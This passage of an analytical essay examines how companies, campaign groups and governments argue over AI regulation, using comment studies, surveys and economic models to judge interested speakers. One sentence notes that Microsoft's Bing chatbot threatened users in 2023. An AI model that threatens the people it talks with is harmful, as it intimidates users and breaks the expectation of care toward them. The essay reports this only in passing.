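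When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, AI safety work lost one of its largest sources of money. Many people whose grants disappeared carried on with the same work, which suggests that their concern about safety was sincere, although other donors replaced some of the money.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used the courts to seek information about who funds its critics. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit critics, including Encode. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked for the group's communications with journalists and congressional offices about the company's restructuring.

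OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk's funding, because Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the restructuring, and hidden funding from him would have been relevant to how much weight that brief deserved. But messages about SB 53 had little to do with the restructuring. Even if Musk had paid for all of Encode's work, that would have had no bearing on whether developers should report serious incidents within 15 days. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, publicly criticised the subpoenas and acknowledged that he might be risking his career, which makes his criticism more credible.

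Encode has also argued from motive. When OpenAI dropped its ballot measure in February 2026, Encode and the children's group Fairplay welcomed the decision in a joint statement, saying "We cannot have industry writing its own rules when it comes to protecting kids" (Fairplay, 2026). They called the measure "ill-conceived" but did not name a provision they objected to. The groups that had criticised the measure's definition of severe harm gave voters and legislators a specific objection they could check.

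## What large samples of comments, interviews and surveys show

The fights described so far became well known partly because someone involved behaved unusually. To learn what is typical, researchers have counted citations in thousands of public comments, interviewed policy experts, analysed Senate testimony and run surveys. This work cannot show that a particular appeal changed a law, but it tests some common beliefs about how different groups argue.

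### Who cites evidence to federal agencies

A US agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before it issues the final version. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner warned of "information capture", in which well-resourced companies could gain an advantage by overwhelming officials with technical material.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They started with 13,698 comments but dropped those shorter than two pages and copies from mass campaigns. Most of the short comments came from individuals, so the results mainly describe people and organisations with the time to write at length.

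The researchers marked up the citations in 101 comments by hand. They then gave a language model a few worked examples of each citation style (hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists) and used it to extract the citations from every comment. Checked against the hand-marked comments, the model found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct. The researchers then compared the groups statistically, controlling for comment length.

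| Commenter | Citations, relative to a business comment of equal length | What they cited |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | Research articles, at about 8 times the business rate |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | Every kind of source, at 2 or more times the business rate |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | Research at over 5 times the business rate, government documents at over 3 times |
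| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | Legal sources, at over 3 times the business rate |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | Less of everything |

Companies cited less than every group except individuals, and they cited mostly websites, which suggests that they were not swamping agencies with technical literature. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

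That conclusion is fair but narrow. Because the comparison holds length constant, it would not show whether companies sent more or longer comments. Businesses were the largest group in the sample, with 709 comments. A company can also give officials its own test results or cost estimates without citing anything. Trade associations often speak for the same companies, so the business figure understates what industry as a whole supplies. The associations may make the legal arguments while their members describe their own experience.

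Citing more sources also doesn't make a comment accurate. A group can cite twenty studies that all favour one side, or cite a good study for something it does not show. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources. For example, a claim that SB 53's main duties fall on start-ups could be heavily footnoted and still be refuted by the law's revenue threshold.

Using terms from the science policy scholar Roger Pielke, the researchers describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen the options before officials, and businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow them. The data do not fully support these labels because they do not record what policies anyone supported. A campaign group can draw on every kind of source and still want only one outcome.

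Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as earlier researchers had found in the food industry, but they found no reliable difference between the groups. Thirty-eight of 779 commenters made 55 percent of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Self-citation can be innocent, since a laboratory that has run the only test of a model has to cite its own work. But an official who reads several long comments from one of these organisations may be seeing the same evidence repeatedly.

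In Tran and colleagues' data, universities' own work made up 40 percent of the research they cited, against 16 percent for businesses. These figures do not support the researchers' statement at one point that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses did stand out somewhat for citing their own preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. Preprints made up 64 percent of the research they cited from their own staff, against 39 percent for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, and all groups cited other people's preprints freely, as is normal in AI.

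It is also unclear how much this evidence matters to agencies. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court.

### What experts saw in early 2024

Public comments are the most visible form of influence. To learn about less visible forms, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewees saw a list of possible channels of influence on AI policy and said which they thought mattered most.

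| Channel | Example | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Telling officials that regulation would lose an arms race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, lobbying through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding university laboratories or supplying their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details of training data | 9 |
| Status | Presenting only the people who build AI as real experts | 7 |
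| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Supporting candidates who oppose regulation | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Tran and colleagues' test most closely matches information overload, a channel that only one interviewee raised. Their result is therefore evidence against an explanation that few of these experts held. It is not evidence for or against agenda-setting, and counting citations cannot show what a company chose to leave out.

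Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, although Andreessen and Sacks have accused large companies of wanting strict rules to keep out competitors. An economist at a think tank said the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model can cost billions. A former congressional staffer disagreed in part, suggesting that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. OpenAI's support for California's children's bill in 2026 fits that description.

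These are informed opinions, and the counts show how many people mentioned a channel, not how much influence it carried. Giving everyone the same list may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. The interviews date from early 2024, before Leading the Future existed, and more experts would probably name donations now.

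Birhane and colleagues' later study used news articles instead of interviews and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Readers can check news articles, unlike confidential interviews, but reporters miss much of the private activity that interviews can reveal.

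### Which appeals speakers use

Agenda-setting was the channel experts named most often, and some of it happens in public. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and identified three recurring ideas: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

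Leach's best evidence shows how caveats disappear. Sam Altman told senators that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also dismissed experts' calls for a pause, saying it was not going to happen. People who believe AI is inevitable can settle a policy question before anyone has discussed its merits.

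Leach also sees a contradiction between calling AI unstoppable and warning that regulation would stall it. The two claims can be consistent if AI will advance somewhere whatever Congress does, and American rules would only move the work abroad. Supporting that argument would take separate evidence about where developers would go.

The study provides weaker evidence about where these ideas came from. Leach, an open critic of the industry, argues that companies introduced them and senators adopted them. William Dally of Nvidia told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. The largest claim about benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a call to pause AI development. Leach set out to find framings that favour industry and did not count how often speakers used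 each one, so the hearings may have contained just as many appeals to safety.

The consultation on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan offers a much larger sample. The government published 10,068 comments, more than the 8,755 that the law firm Mintz had reported. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), uses a language model to sort the comments into six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" and "safety advocate", and examines 45 submissions closely. Except for its last row, the table draws on that closer examination.

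| Speaker | Main appeals | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Meta, Amazon | American leadership, speed | Fewer obstacles; for OpenAI and Meta, one federal standard |
| Microsoft, IBM | Trust as a condition for people to adopt AI | Voluntary, risk-based standards |
| Anthropic | National security | Testing of powerful models, export controls |
| Venture capital firms | Start-ups, competition | Federal preemption, little liability |
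| Johnson & Johnson, PepsiCo, JPMorgan | Responsible use | Voluntary standards, training for workers |
| Civil rights and digital rights groups | Fairness, accountability, democracy | Audits, public notice, redress for people harmed |
| A group of 463 highly critical comments | Theft of creative work, lost jobs | Stronger copyright, strict rules or a halt |

Companies sometimes used the same appeal to support different policies. Meta and Anthropic both cited national security, but Meta argued that exporting open models would strengthen the United States, while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some model weights. Carvão and colleagues also found that companies rarely mentioned discrimination, a central concern of the civil rights groups. Some of this disagreement was hard to see because companies and nonprofits both talked about "safety". Companies mostly meant technical reliability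 and security, while many nonprofits also meant protection from unfair treatment.

The totals for the whole sample are less useful. Carvão and colleagues placed 9,318 comments under "civil society", including those from individuals, large companies outside technology and all trade associations. This puts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in the same category as groups that oppose nearly everything the Chamber asked for. In a trial, two language models agreed on about 85 percent of the outlooks, which is reasonable but leaves many doubtful cases.

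People chose whether to write, as they did in the British copyright consultation, so the comments cannot be the "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI" that the Harvard team calls them. Some commenters also had help writing. Tran and colleagues show two nearly identical letters against AI training on creative work, one from an artist and the other from the owner of a small animation business. Both writers may have believed what they sent, whereas some commenters in the net neutrality fight were invented.

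*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments with the finished Action Plan using topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together. Individuals wrote mostly about AI's effects on life, while other commenters wrote more about its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns, which were security, policy and development. This fits the view that companies set the agenda. But the administration had asked for ways to remove barriers to AI before anyone commented, so companies may have been recommending what officials already wanted.

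### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Surveys that recruit their respondents avoid the problem of self-selected commenters. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education.

They used a conjoint experiment, which works as follows:

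1. Each person reads a short, balanced account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare.
2. The person sees two hypothetical proposals for regulating it. The proposals vary in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies are in charge, and whether the rules are national or international.
3. The person picks one proposal and rates both.
4. The researchers compare how often people chose proposals with each feature, averaged over all the combinations.

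People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap was about four times as large as the preference for government over company control, or for international over national rules. It was widest in Britain, Germany and the United States and smaller in India. People in China also chose safety more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Left-right ideology made no clear difference, but people who saw AI as risky favoured safety more strongly.

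Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American emphasis on innovation is out of step with what Americans want. The data support this for the broad goal, but a 12-point gap also means that many people chose innovation. Respondents chose between stated goals and didn't have to judge whether a particular audit would improve safety or what it would cost, which are the usual disputes over a real bill. Someone who puts safety first could still have opposed SB 1047 after accepting Meta's argument against it.

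The experiment varied the content of the proposals, not the messages about them, so it also cannot show how far an appeal to safety or to the race with China would change anyone's mind. To test that, researchers would describe the same bill to everyone, show randomly assigned groups different arguments about it or none, and compare the groups' support. They would also need to question participants again weeks later and show some of them arguments from both sides, because voters in a real campaign usually hear a reply. The rival polls on SB 1047 were not tests of this kind.

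### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Almost everyone in these debates says that AI policy should follow the evidence. They disagree about what to do while the evidence is thin.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much proof can delay the rules that would have produced that proof. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research before governments acted. They also ask readers to guess which of three unlabelled quotations is about AI. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

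People can use the same words to deny a known danger and to question an uncertain one, so the resemblance, though striking, proves less than it seems to. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so a demand for more proof in 1965 ignored existing evidence. Nobody had comparable evidence in 2024 that an AI model would cause mass casualties.

The argument's other claim, that the available evidence is biased, is stronger. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Subtle harms are also harder to measure than obvious ones, and there is no data on disasters that have not happened yet. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 academics behind a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose ties to companies that regulation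 might affect. The five include Fei-Fei Li and Ion Stoica, who both opposed SB 1047. The academics later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming those people. Readers should have had that information, though it does not refute the call.

The case for demanding evidence does not depend on those ties. Those 17 academics asked for a high standard of proof only before "highly committal policy". A ban or a licensing system is expensive if it targets the wrong danger, and legislatures are usually slow to repeal one. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is are not based on past data. If a guess is enough to justify a restriction, it is hard to say what would not be. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, would keep existing rules until people understand what risks AI adds to those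 of other software. His firm benefits from waiting, but the US government's report on open-weight models had used the same test of added risk earlier that year.

Casper and colleagues accept part of this. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt reporting requirements sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

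This distinction resolves much of the dispute. It also fits Newsom's decisions. He vetoed a bill that would have banned some releases, citing the need for empirical evidence, then signed one that mostly requires developers to publish and report. But the distinction is not always clear. One of the 15 measures would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers, which could affect liability and so influence what developers release. Casper and colleagues call the cost of some extra paperwork "practically negligible", which may be true of registration but is less convincing for independent assessments. Opponents also fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information.

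Officials can also collect evidence in ways that make it hard to judge. The expert group that Newsom appointed received more than 60 responses to its draft, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter, a much better balance than in the federal consultation. But the group summarised the responses without saying who had made which point, which protected contributors' privacy but left readers unable to tell whether a suggestion came from someone who stood to gain from it.

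Tran and colleagues say that businesses' sparse citations conflict with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and they see those calls as a possible delaying tactic. Some of the businesses in their sample may never have made such a call, and a business that asks for proof of harm does not have to supply it. But companies also make claims they are well placed to document, such as what a rule would cost them or which products they would withdraw. OpenAI, for example, gave no such figures with its copyright proposals to the White House.

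## How to tell a principled position from an interested one

An official who receives a letter about an AI bill can rarely check everything in it, so the decision depends partly on how far to trust the people who signed. The people with the most to gain are often also the best informed. A developer has the best idea of what an audit would cost it, and a campaign group that has spent years on one danger may understand it better than legislators do. Officials would lose that knowledge if they ignored interested speakers, so it is better to ask how likely those speakers would have been to say the same thing if it were false.

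### What a statement is worth

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a bill would seriously harm small firms. A trade group that opposes the bill then announces that it would. Trade groups usually say this about bills they oppose, so suppose the chance of the announcement is 95 percent if the harm is real and 90 percent if it is not. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the official's new estimate:

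(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 31 percent

The announcement has barely changed anything. Now suppose that a campaign group that supports the bill admits that it would seriously harm small firms. This is a statement against interest, because the admission could cost the group its bill. Many supporters would keep quiet even if they knew of the harm, so put the chance of an admission at 40 percent if the harm is real. Put it at 5 percent if it is not, since the group could be mistaken or want to look fair-minded:

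(0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.120 / 0.155 ≈ 77 percent

These probabilities are invented, but in general, how much a statement should change the official's estimate depends on how much more likely the statement is if the harm is real than if it is not. The admission is eight times as likely, and the trade group's announcement only 1.06 times. Ten trade groups making the same announcement would raise the estimate only to 42 percent, and only if each had decided independently what to say, which groups with overlapping members seldom do. Silence from a trade group that nearly always complains would be more informative, lowering the estimate to 18 percent.

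The trade group can offer stronger evidence even if its stake in the outcome stays the same. Suppose it publishes audited compliance costs for firms of different sizes, and the probability that it could do so is 60 percent if the harm is real and 10 percent if it is not. The official's estimate of the probability that the harm is real would then rise to 72 percent, almost as high as after the admission.

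### How much a biased adviser can say

Often a speaker can offer only what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker gives up nothing to make and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a well-informed speaker talks this way to someone whose decision affects them both, the speaker can credibly reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The speaker can convey more when the two parties' interests are closer.

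Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, sets out a simple version of the model, which we can apply to an AI rule:

1. A company knows how lenient the rule ought to be, on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 1 (most lenient). The official knows only that every value is equally likely.
2. The official wants to set the rule at the right value. The company wants it more lenient than that by a fixed amount, *b*, which is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the one it wants.
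3. The company sends a message, and the official then chooses the rule.

With a bias of 0.1, a company that knew the right value was 0.5 would report 0.6, and it would get what it wanted if the official believed exact figures. But the official would expect this and mark the figure down, the company would inflate it further, and exact reports would become meaningless.

A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the company says only whether the right value is below or above some cut-off, *c*. The official's best response is the middle of the range, which is *c*/2 after "below" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "above". For both messages to be honest, a company that knows the value is exactly *c* must have no preference between them. It wants a rule of *c* + *b*, so that point must lie halfway between the official's two choices:

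*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], and therefore *c* = ½ − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The company can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the official responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A company at the cut-off wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses. Even these two crude messages reduce the official's expected squared error by 63 percent compared with hearing nothing and choosing 0.5.

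At a bias of 0.25 the cut-off reaches zero, so a company with that bias or a larger one can say nothing credible. A smaller bias allows more detail. By the condition Dean (2017) derives in *Cheap Talk*, a company with a bias of 0.05 can use three messages, and one with a bias of 0.01 can use seven. The model does not guarantee that the official will listen, though. If the official expects the messages to be noise, the company has no reason to send informative ones.

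"Below 0.3" also covers a much narrower range than "above 0.3", so the company's plea for leniency is vaguer than its concession that a fairly strict rule would do. When an interested party gives an exact forecast that can't be checked, such as the number of jobs a bill will destroy, a reader should take it to mean only "a lot".

A lobbyist who wants a bill to fail whatever the facts can't credibly say whether it is bad, but asking which part is worst may still be informative. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale, and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller can honestly say which good is better, because doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a lobbyist who would gain equally from the removal of either of two sections could credibly say which does more damage. Wolitzky is unsure how robust such results are,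 since even a slight preference of the speaker's own could decide the answer. A company might well name the section that costs it the most, even if the other does more damage.

### Checkable claims and opposed interests

Anyone can check much of what people say about an AI bill by reading its text. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) contrasts a carmaker's fuel economy figures, which scientists can test, with the opinion of a doctor who tells a patient to join a clinical trial and earns a fee for the referral. Nobody can establish whether the doctor really thinks the trial is a good idea.

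When a speaker could prove a claim but doesn't, a sceptical reader can learn from the lack of proof. Suppose a rule would cost a company $1 million, $5 million or $10 million a year, and the company's accounts would show the true figure. The company wants the official considering the rule to believe that the cost is high, so it would publish its accounts if the cost were $10 million. The official could therefore assume that a company that doesn't publish faces a cost of $5 million at most. A company facing $5 million then has a reason to publish too, to show that its cost isn't $1 million. The official could then infer that a company that still doesn't publish faces a cost of $1 million.

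By this reasoning, OpenAI's failure to tell the White House what copyright licences would cost is weak evidence that the cost was bearable. The argument works only if the reader knows that the company has the figure and could release it. OpenAI may have had no estimate, or one that it did not want publishers to see while negotiating with them.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985), Milgrom and Roberts studied whether competition between interested parties brings out the relevant facts when the parties can prove what they say. A sceptical decision maker who knows the subject and what each party wants may not need competition. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed one, but it helps more when the parties' interests are strongly opposed, since each then has a reason to reveal whatever the other leaves out.

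Both results fit the AI cases. In the New York copyright case, OpenAI had a strong motive to investigate a study its opponents cited, and it found that they had funded it. The pollsters and the critic who agreed on wording for a question about SB 1047 produced a better poll than either side had alone. But the two super PAC networks in Alex Bores's race were also fierce opponents, and they spent more than $20 million without telling voters much about the RAISE Act, the law he had written. Voters had little time to check claims, and the networks' attacks on each other's donors were more persuasive than the text of the law.

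### Eight tests

A test of motive is useful only if someone merely protecting an interest would probably fail it. The eight tests below differ a good deal in how well they meet that standard, and each can mislead.

**Does the objection name a provision?** An objection that does so gives legislators something to fix. A speaker who names none may oppose any rule at all, as Senator Wiener implied when he said that OpenAI's letter criticised nothing in SB 1047. This is a weak test, because a company with enough lawyers can find faulty provisions in any bill, as Meta did in the 134 pages it sent European governments. A parent or a small charity may have a sound worry without knowing which section it concerns. Some principled objections also apply to a whole law, for example that Congress, not a state, should write it.

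**Does the position move when legislators amend that provision?** If it doesn't, the stated reason may not have been the real one. Andreessen Horowitz had fought SB 1047 on behalf of start-ups and still objected to SB 53, which largely exempted them. But the firm had other objections, and a speaker with several sincere objections can reasonably keep opposing a bill after one is met. A softened position can also mislead if the amendment saved the speaker money, as with Meta and SB 53. The most informative amendments meet the stated objection without changing the speaker's own costs. If a large developer says that a bill will crush small firms, and legislators exempt those firms, it is worth checking whether the developer still objects in its next letter.

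**Does the position hold when the speaker's interests change?** Cédric O's change of position on AI regulation after he joined Mistral suggests that his interests influenced his view, but other circumstances usually change along with a person's interests. A long record can show that someone held a view before it became profitable, but not that they would keep it if it began to work against their interests.

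**Does the speaker apply the principle when it goes against their own interests?** This is probably the best of the eight tests, because an interested speaker has a direct reason to fail it. OpenAI, for example, defends training on other people's work but forbids rivals to train on its own output. Still, two cases that look alike may differ in a relevant way, and an inconsistent speaker may also be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of rejecting a neighbour's advice to exercise because the neighbour does not exercise, a mistake known as *tu quoque* ("you too").

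**Do private and public statements agree?** People choose their public arguments for effect, so internal documents can reveal motives that those arguments leave out. The organisers of the broadband industry's net neutrality campaign, for example, wrote privately that they wanted to give a regulator "intellectual cover". But outsiders see such documents only after a leak, a lawsuit or an investigation. A lack of leaked documents is therefore no sign of honesty, and an organisation that has been exposed this way will look worse than an equally cynical one that has not.

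**Are the facts right?** Y Combinator's letter on SB 1047 was wrong in its warning about jail. But sincere people make errors too, often because they are reading an old draft, so a single mistake is poor evidence of bad faith. Repeating it after a public correction is stronger evidence. A well-advised company may also get every fact right for purely commercial reasons. Checking the facts is therefore more useful for judging the claim, which usually matters more, than for judging the speaker.

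**Does the speaker disclose who pays?** OpenAI's funding of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition shows why this matters, and there is evidence that the problem extends well beyond AI. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched donations from the foundations of large US companies with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. A nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if it had received a grant from that company in the previous year. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' did. When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the company had written. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, two and a half times as much as corporate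 political action committees contribute.

Disclosure can mislead as well. Loewenstein and colleagues report that many people take advice at face value even when the adviser has a conflict of interest. Others may overreact and reject good advice. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict sometimes feel freer to act on it. A funding statement is most useful for deciding which claims to check first.

**Do people without a stake agree?** European Parliament staff confirmed that the technical standards for the AI Act were late, although the delay embarrassed the EU. Such support is valuable but rare. People who understand a frontier model well enough to judge a rule about it often work for a developer, own shares in one or depend on grants. People with no connection to the subject may know too little, and some apparent outsiders have ties they did not mention, as did five of the 17 academics behind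 the call for evidence-based AI policy.

### The tests applied

In the table, "yes" means the record on that test favours a principled reading, "no" means it counts against one, and "unknown" means there is too little on record to judge.

| Party and position | Names a provision | Moves with amendments | Survives a change of interest | Applied where costly | Private matches public | Facts right | Funding disclosed | Outsiders agree |
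|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: the law should protect open models | Yes | Yes | Mixed | No | Mixed | Mixed | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI: powerful AI needs binding rules | Mixed | Mixed | No | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | No | Yes |
| Anthropic: the most capable models need mandatory safety rules | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Mixed | Unknown | Mixed | Mixed | Yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz: AI rules hurt start-ups | Mixed | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
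| EFF: copyright should leave room for AI training | Does not apply | Does not apply | Mixed | Unknown | Unknown | Mixed | Yes | Mixed |
| Common Sense Media: chatbots need strict rules for children | Yes | Mixed | Yes | Mixed | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Mixed |
| Trump administration: state AI laws hold back innovation | Mixed | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown | Mixed | Does not apply | Mixed |

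Adding up the yeses would be a mistake. Two of Meta's four (naming a provision and softening its position when that provision was removed) are what we would expect from any well-run company facing a large liability. Its "no" is more informative, because Meta has praised openness while withholding the models it sells. On the merits, the last column helps Meta most, because the California committee that backed SB 1047 shared Meta's doubts about modified copies.

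OpenAI fails the test of keeping its position when its interests change, because it asked for licences and then fought SB 1047. It rates only "mixed" on accepting costs, because it could comply fairly cheaply with the children's chatbot law it supported. Many people with no commercial stake, including many who distrust OpenAI, agree that some binding rules are needed.

Anthropic and EFF both get a "mixed" on whether their positions survive a change of interest, for the same reason. EFF defended fair use before chatbots existed, and Anthropic's founders worried about safety before they had a product, but neither group's interest has since turned clearly against its view. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons harmed its interests, but it concerned a different principle. The safety rules Anthropic wants would bind it and probably also hurt its competitors.

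Common Sense Media did face something like that situation. Its harsh rating of ChatGPT for Teens embarrassed an ally but also protected its own reputation for independence, so it gets a "mixed" for cost. Andreessen Horowitz is harder to assess because its interest and its stated principle have coincided throughout. Its record would look the same whether or not the firm was sincere. Like Anthropic, it gets a "mixed" on funding because the donations are public but pay for campaigning by groups whose names don't indicate a connection to AI.

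The Trump administration most clearly fails the consistency test, because its own reviews can slow companies down more than the state laws it opposed. The funding test does not apply to a government, which has no donors in the sense that a nonprofit does, but David Sacks's technology investments raised much the same concern.

### What the tests cannot settle

Even perfect test results would mostly show whether people believe what they say, and people can sincerely believe what serves their interests. A company hires people who like its strategy, promotes those who defend it well, and surrounds them with colleagues who agree. After a few years, its head of policy may be wholly convinced that what is good for the company is good for the public. Campaign groups select their staff in the same way. Such a person could be sincere and still hold an interested position, in the sense that no argument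 on the merits would have changed it.

Donors cause a related problem when they pay people who already agree with them. Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. The first is that nonprofits sell their comments. They cite an association of children's dentists that called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, then called the evidence "unclear" after receiving $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation. The second is that a company finds nonprofits that already agree with it on a particular rule and helps them to be heard. Nobody lies in the second case, but officials who do not know about the money will still overestimate the company's independent support. As with the donors who fund AI safety experts, testing each person's sincerity would not detect the distortion.

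Honest changes of mind look much like opportunism. Sam Altman's reversal on licences could be either. A change is more credible if people explain what changed their minds and point to something others could see at the time. It is more credible still if the new view is inconvenient for them. Holden Karnofsky, for example, had to abandon a published argument when he began to worry about AI catastrophe.

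Sacrifices made to show sincerity deserve some suspicion too. A sacrifice is most informative when an insincere speaker would lose more by it than a sincere one. Economists call it "burning money" when everyone would lose the same amount, and *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* notes that even this can convey information in some situations. Dan Hendrycks gave up a stake in an AI security company that was worth the same whether or not he was sincere about SB 1047. But giving it up did answer the charge that he backed the bill to profit from the stake, because someone with that motive would have had no reason to give it up.

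Reputational gains can offset the cost of taking a position. If a company turns down a $200 million contract and expects the publicity to bring in $250 million of new business, it has made an investment. The relevant figure, which outsiders can only guess at, is the cost the company could reasonably have expected at the time minus the likely benefits.

Finding a motive does not show that a position is wrong. In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that people are wrong and going straight on to explain how they came to be so silly. Readers can just as easily make the opposite error of trusting people who seem to have no stake, such as librarians and worried parents, who can also be mistaken. According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton holds that attacks on a speaker are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when they bear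 on the point at issue.

In policy disputes, a speaker's motive matters when the speaker asks us to take something on trust. If Meta says that a bill makes it liable for copies of its models that strangers have modified, we can check by reading the bill, so its motive is irrelevant. But we cannot check Meta's claim that it will stop releasing models if the bill passes, so it matters a great deal that the threat is useful to Meta whether or not it would follow through.

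### Reading a new open letter

These steps take about an hour for a typical letter, most of it on the third.

1. Write down what the signatories want officials to do, in one sentence. If the letter is too vague for that, look for a bill or decision that is pending the same week.
2. Underline the factual claims and set aside the appeals to safety, freedom or leadership. Either side could probably have used those.
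3. Check the two or three claims that matter most against the current text of the bill. Make sure that it is the same version the signatories were reading.
4. For claims that you cannot check, ask how likely these signatories would have been to make them anyway. If the answer is "almost certain", leave your opinion roughly where it was.
5. Look for signatories who stand to lose from what they are asking for, and work out what signing really cost them. OpenAI and Google risked very little by adding their names to the open-weights letter.
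6. Find out who organised the letter and who paid for the campaign around it. Treat several groups with the same funder as one voice until you have a reason not to.
7. Notice what is missing, as Chinese models were from the open-weights letter.
8. Read the best reply from the other side, and note which facts both sides accept.
9. Decide whether the proposal is a good one before deciding what you think of the people behind it. If legislators later amend the bill, go back and see who has changed position.
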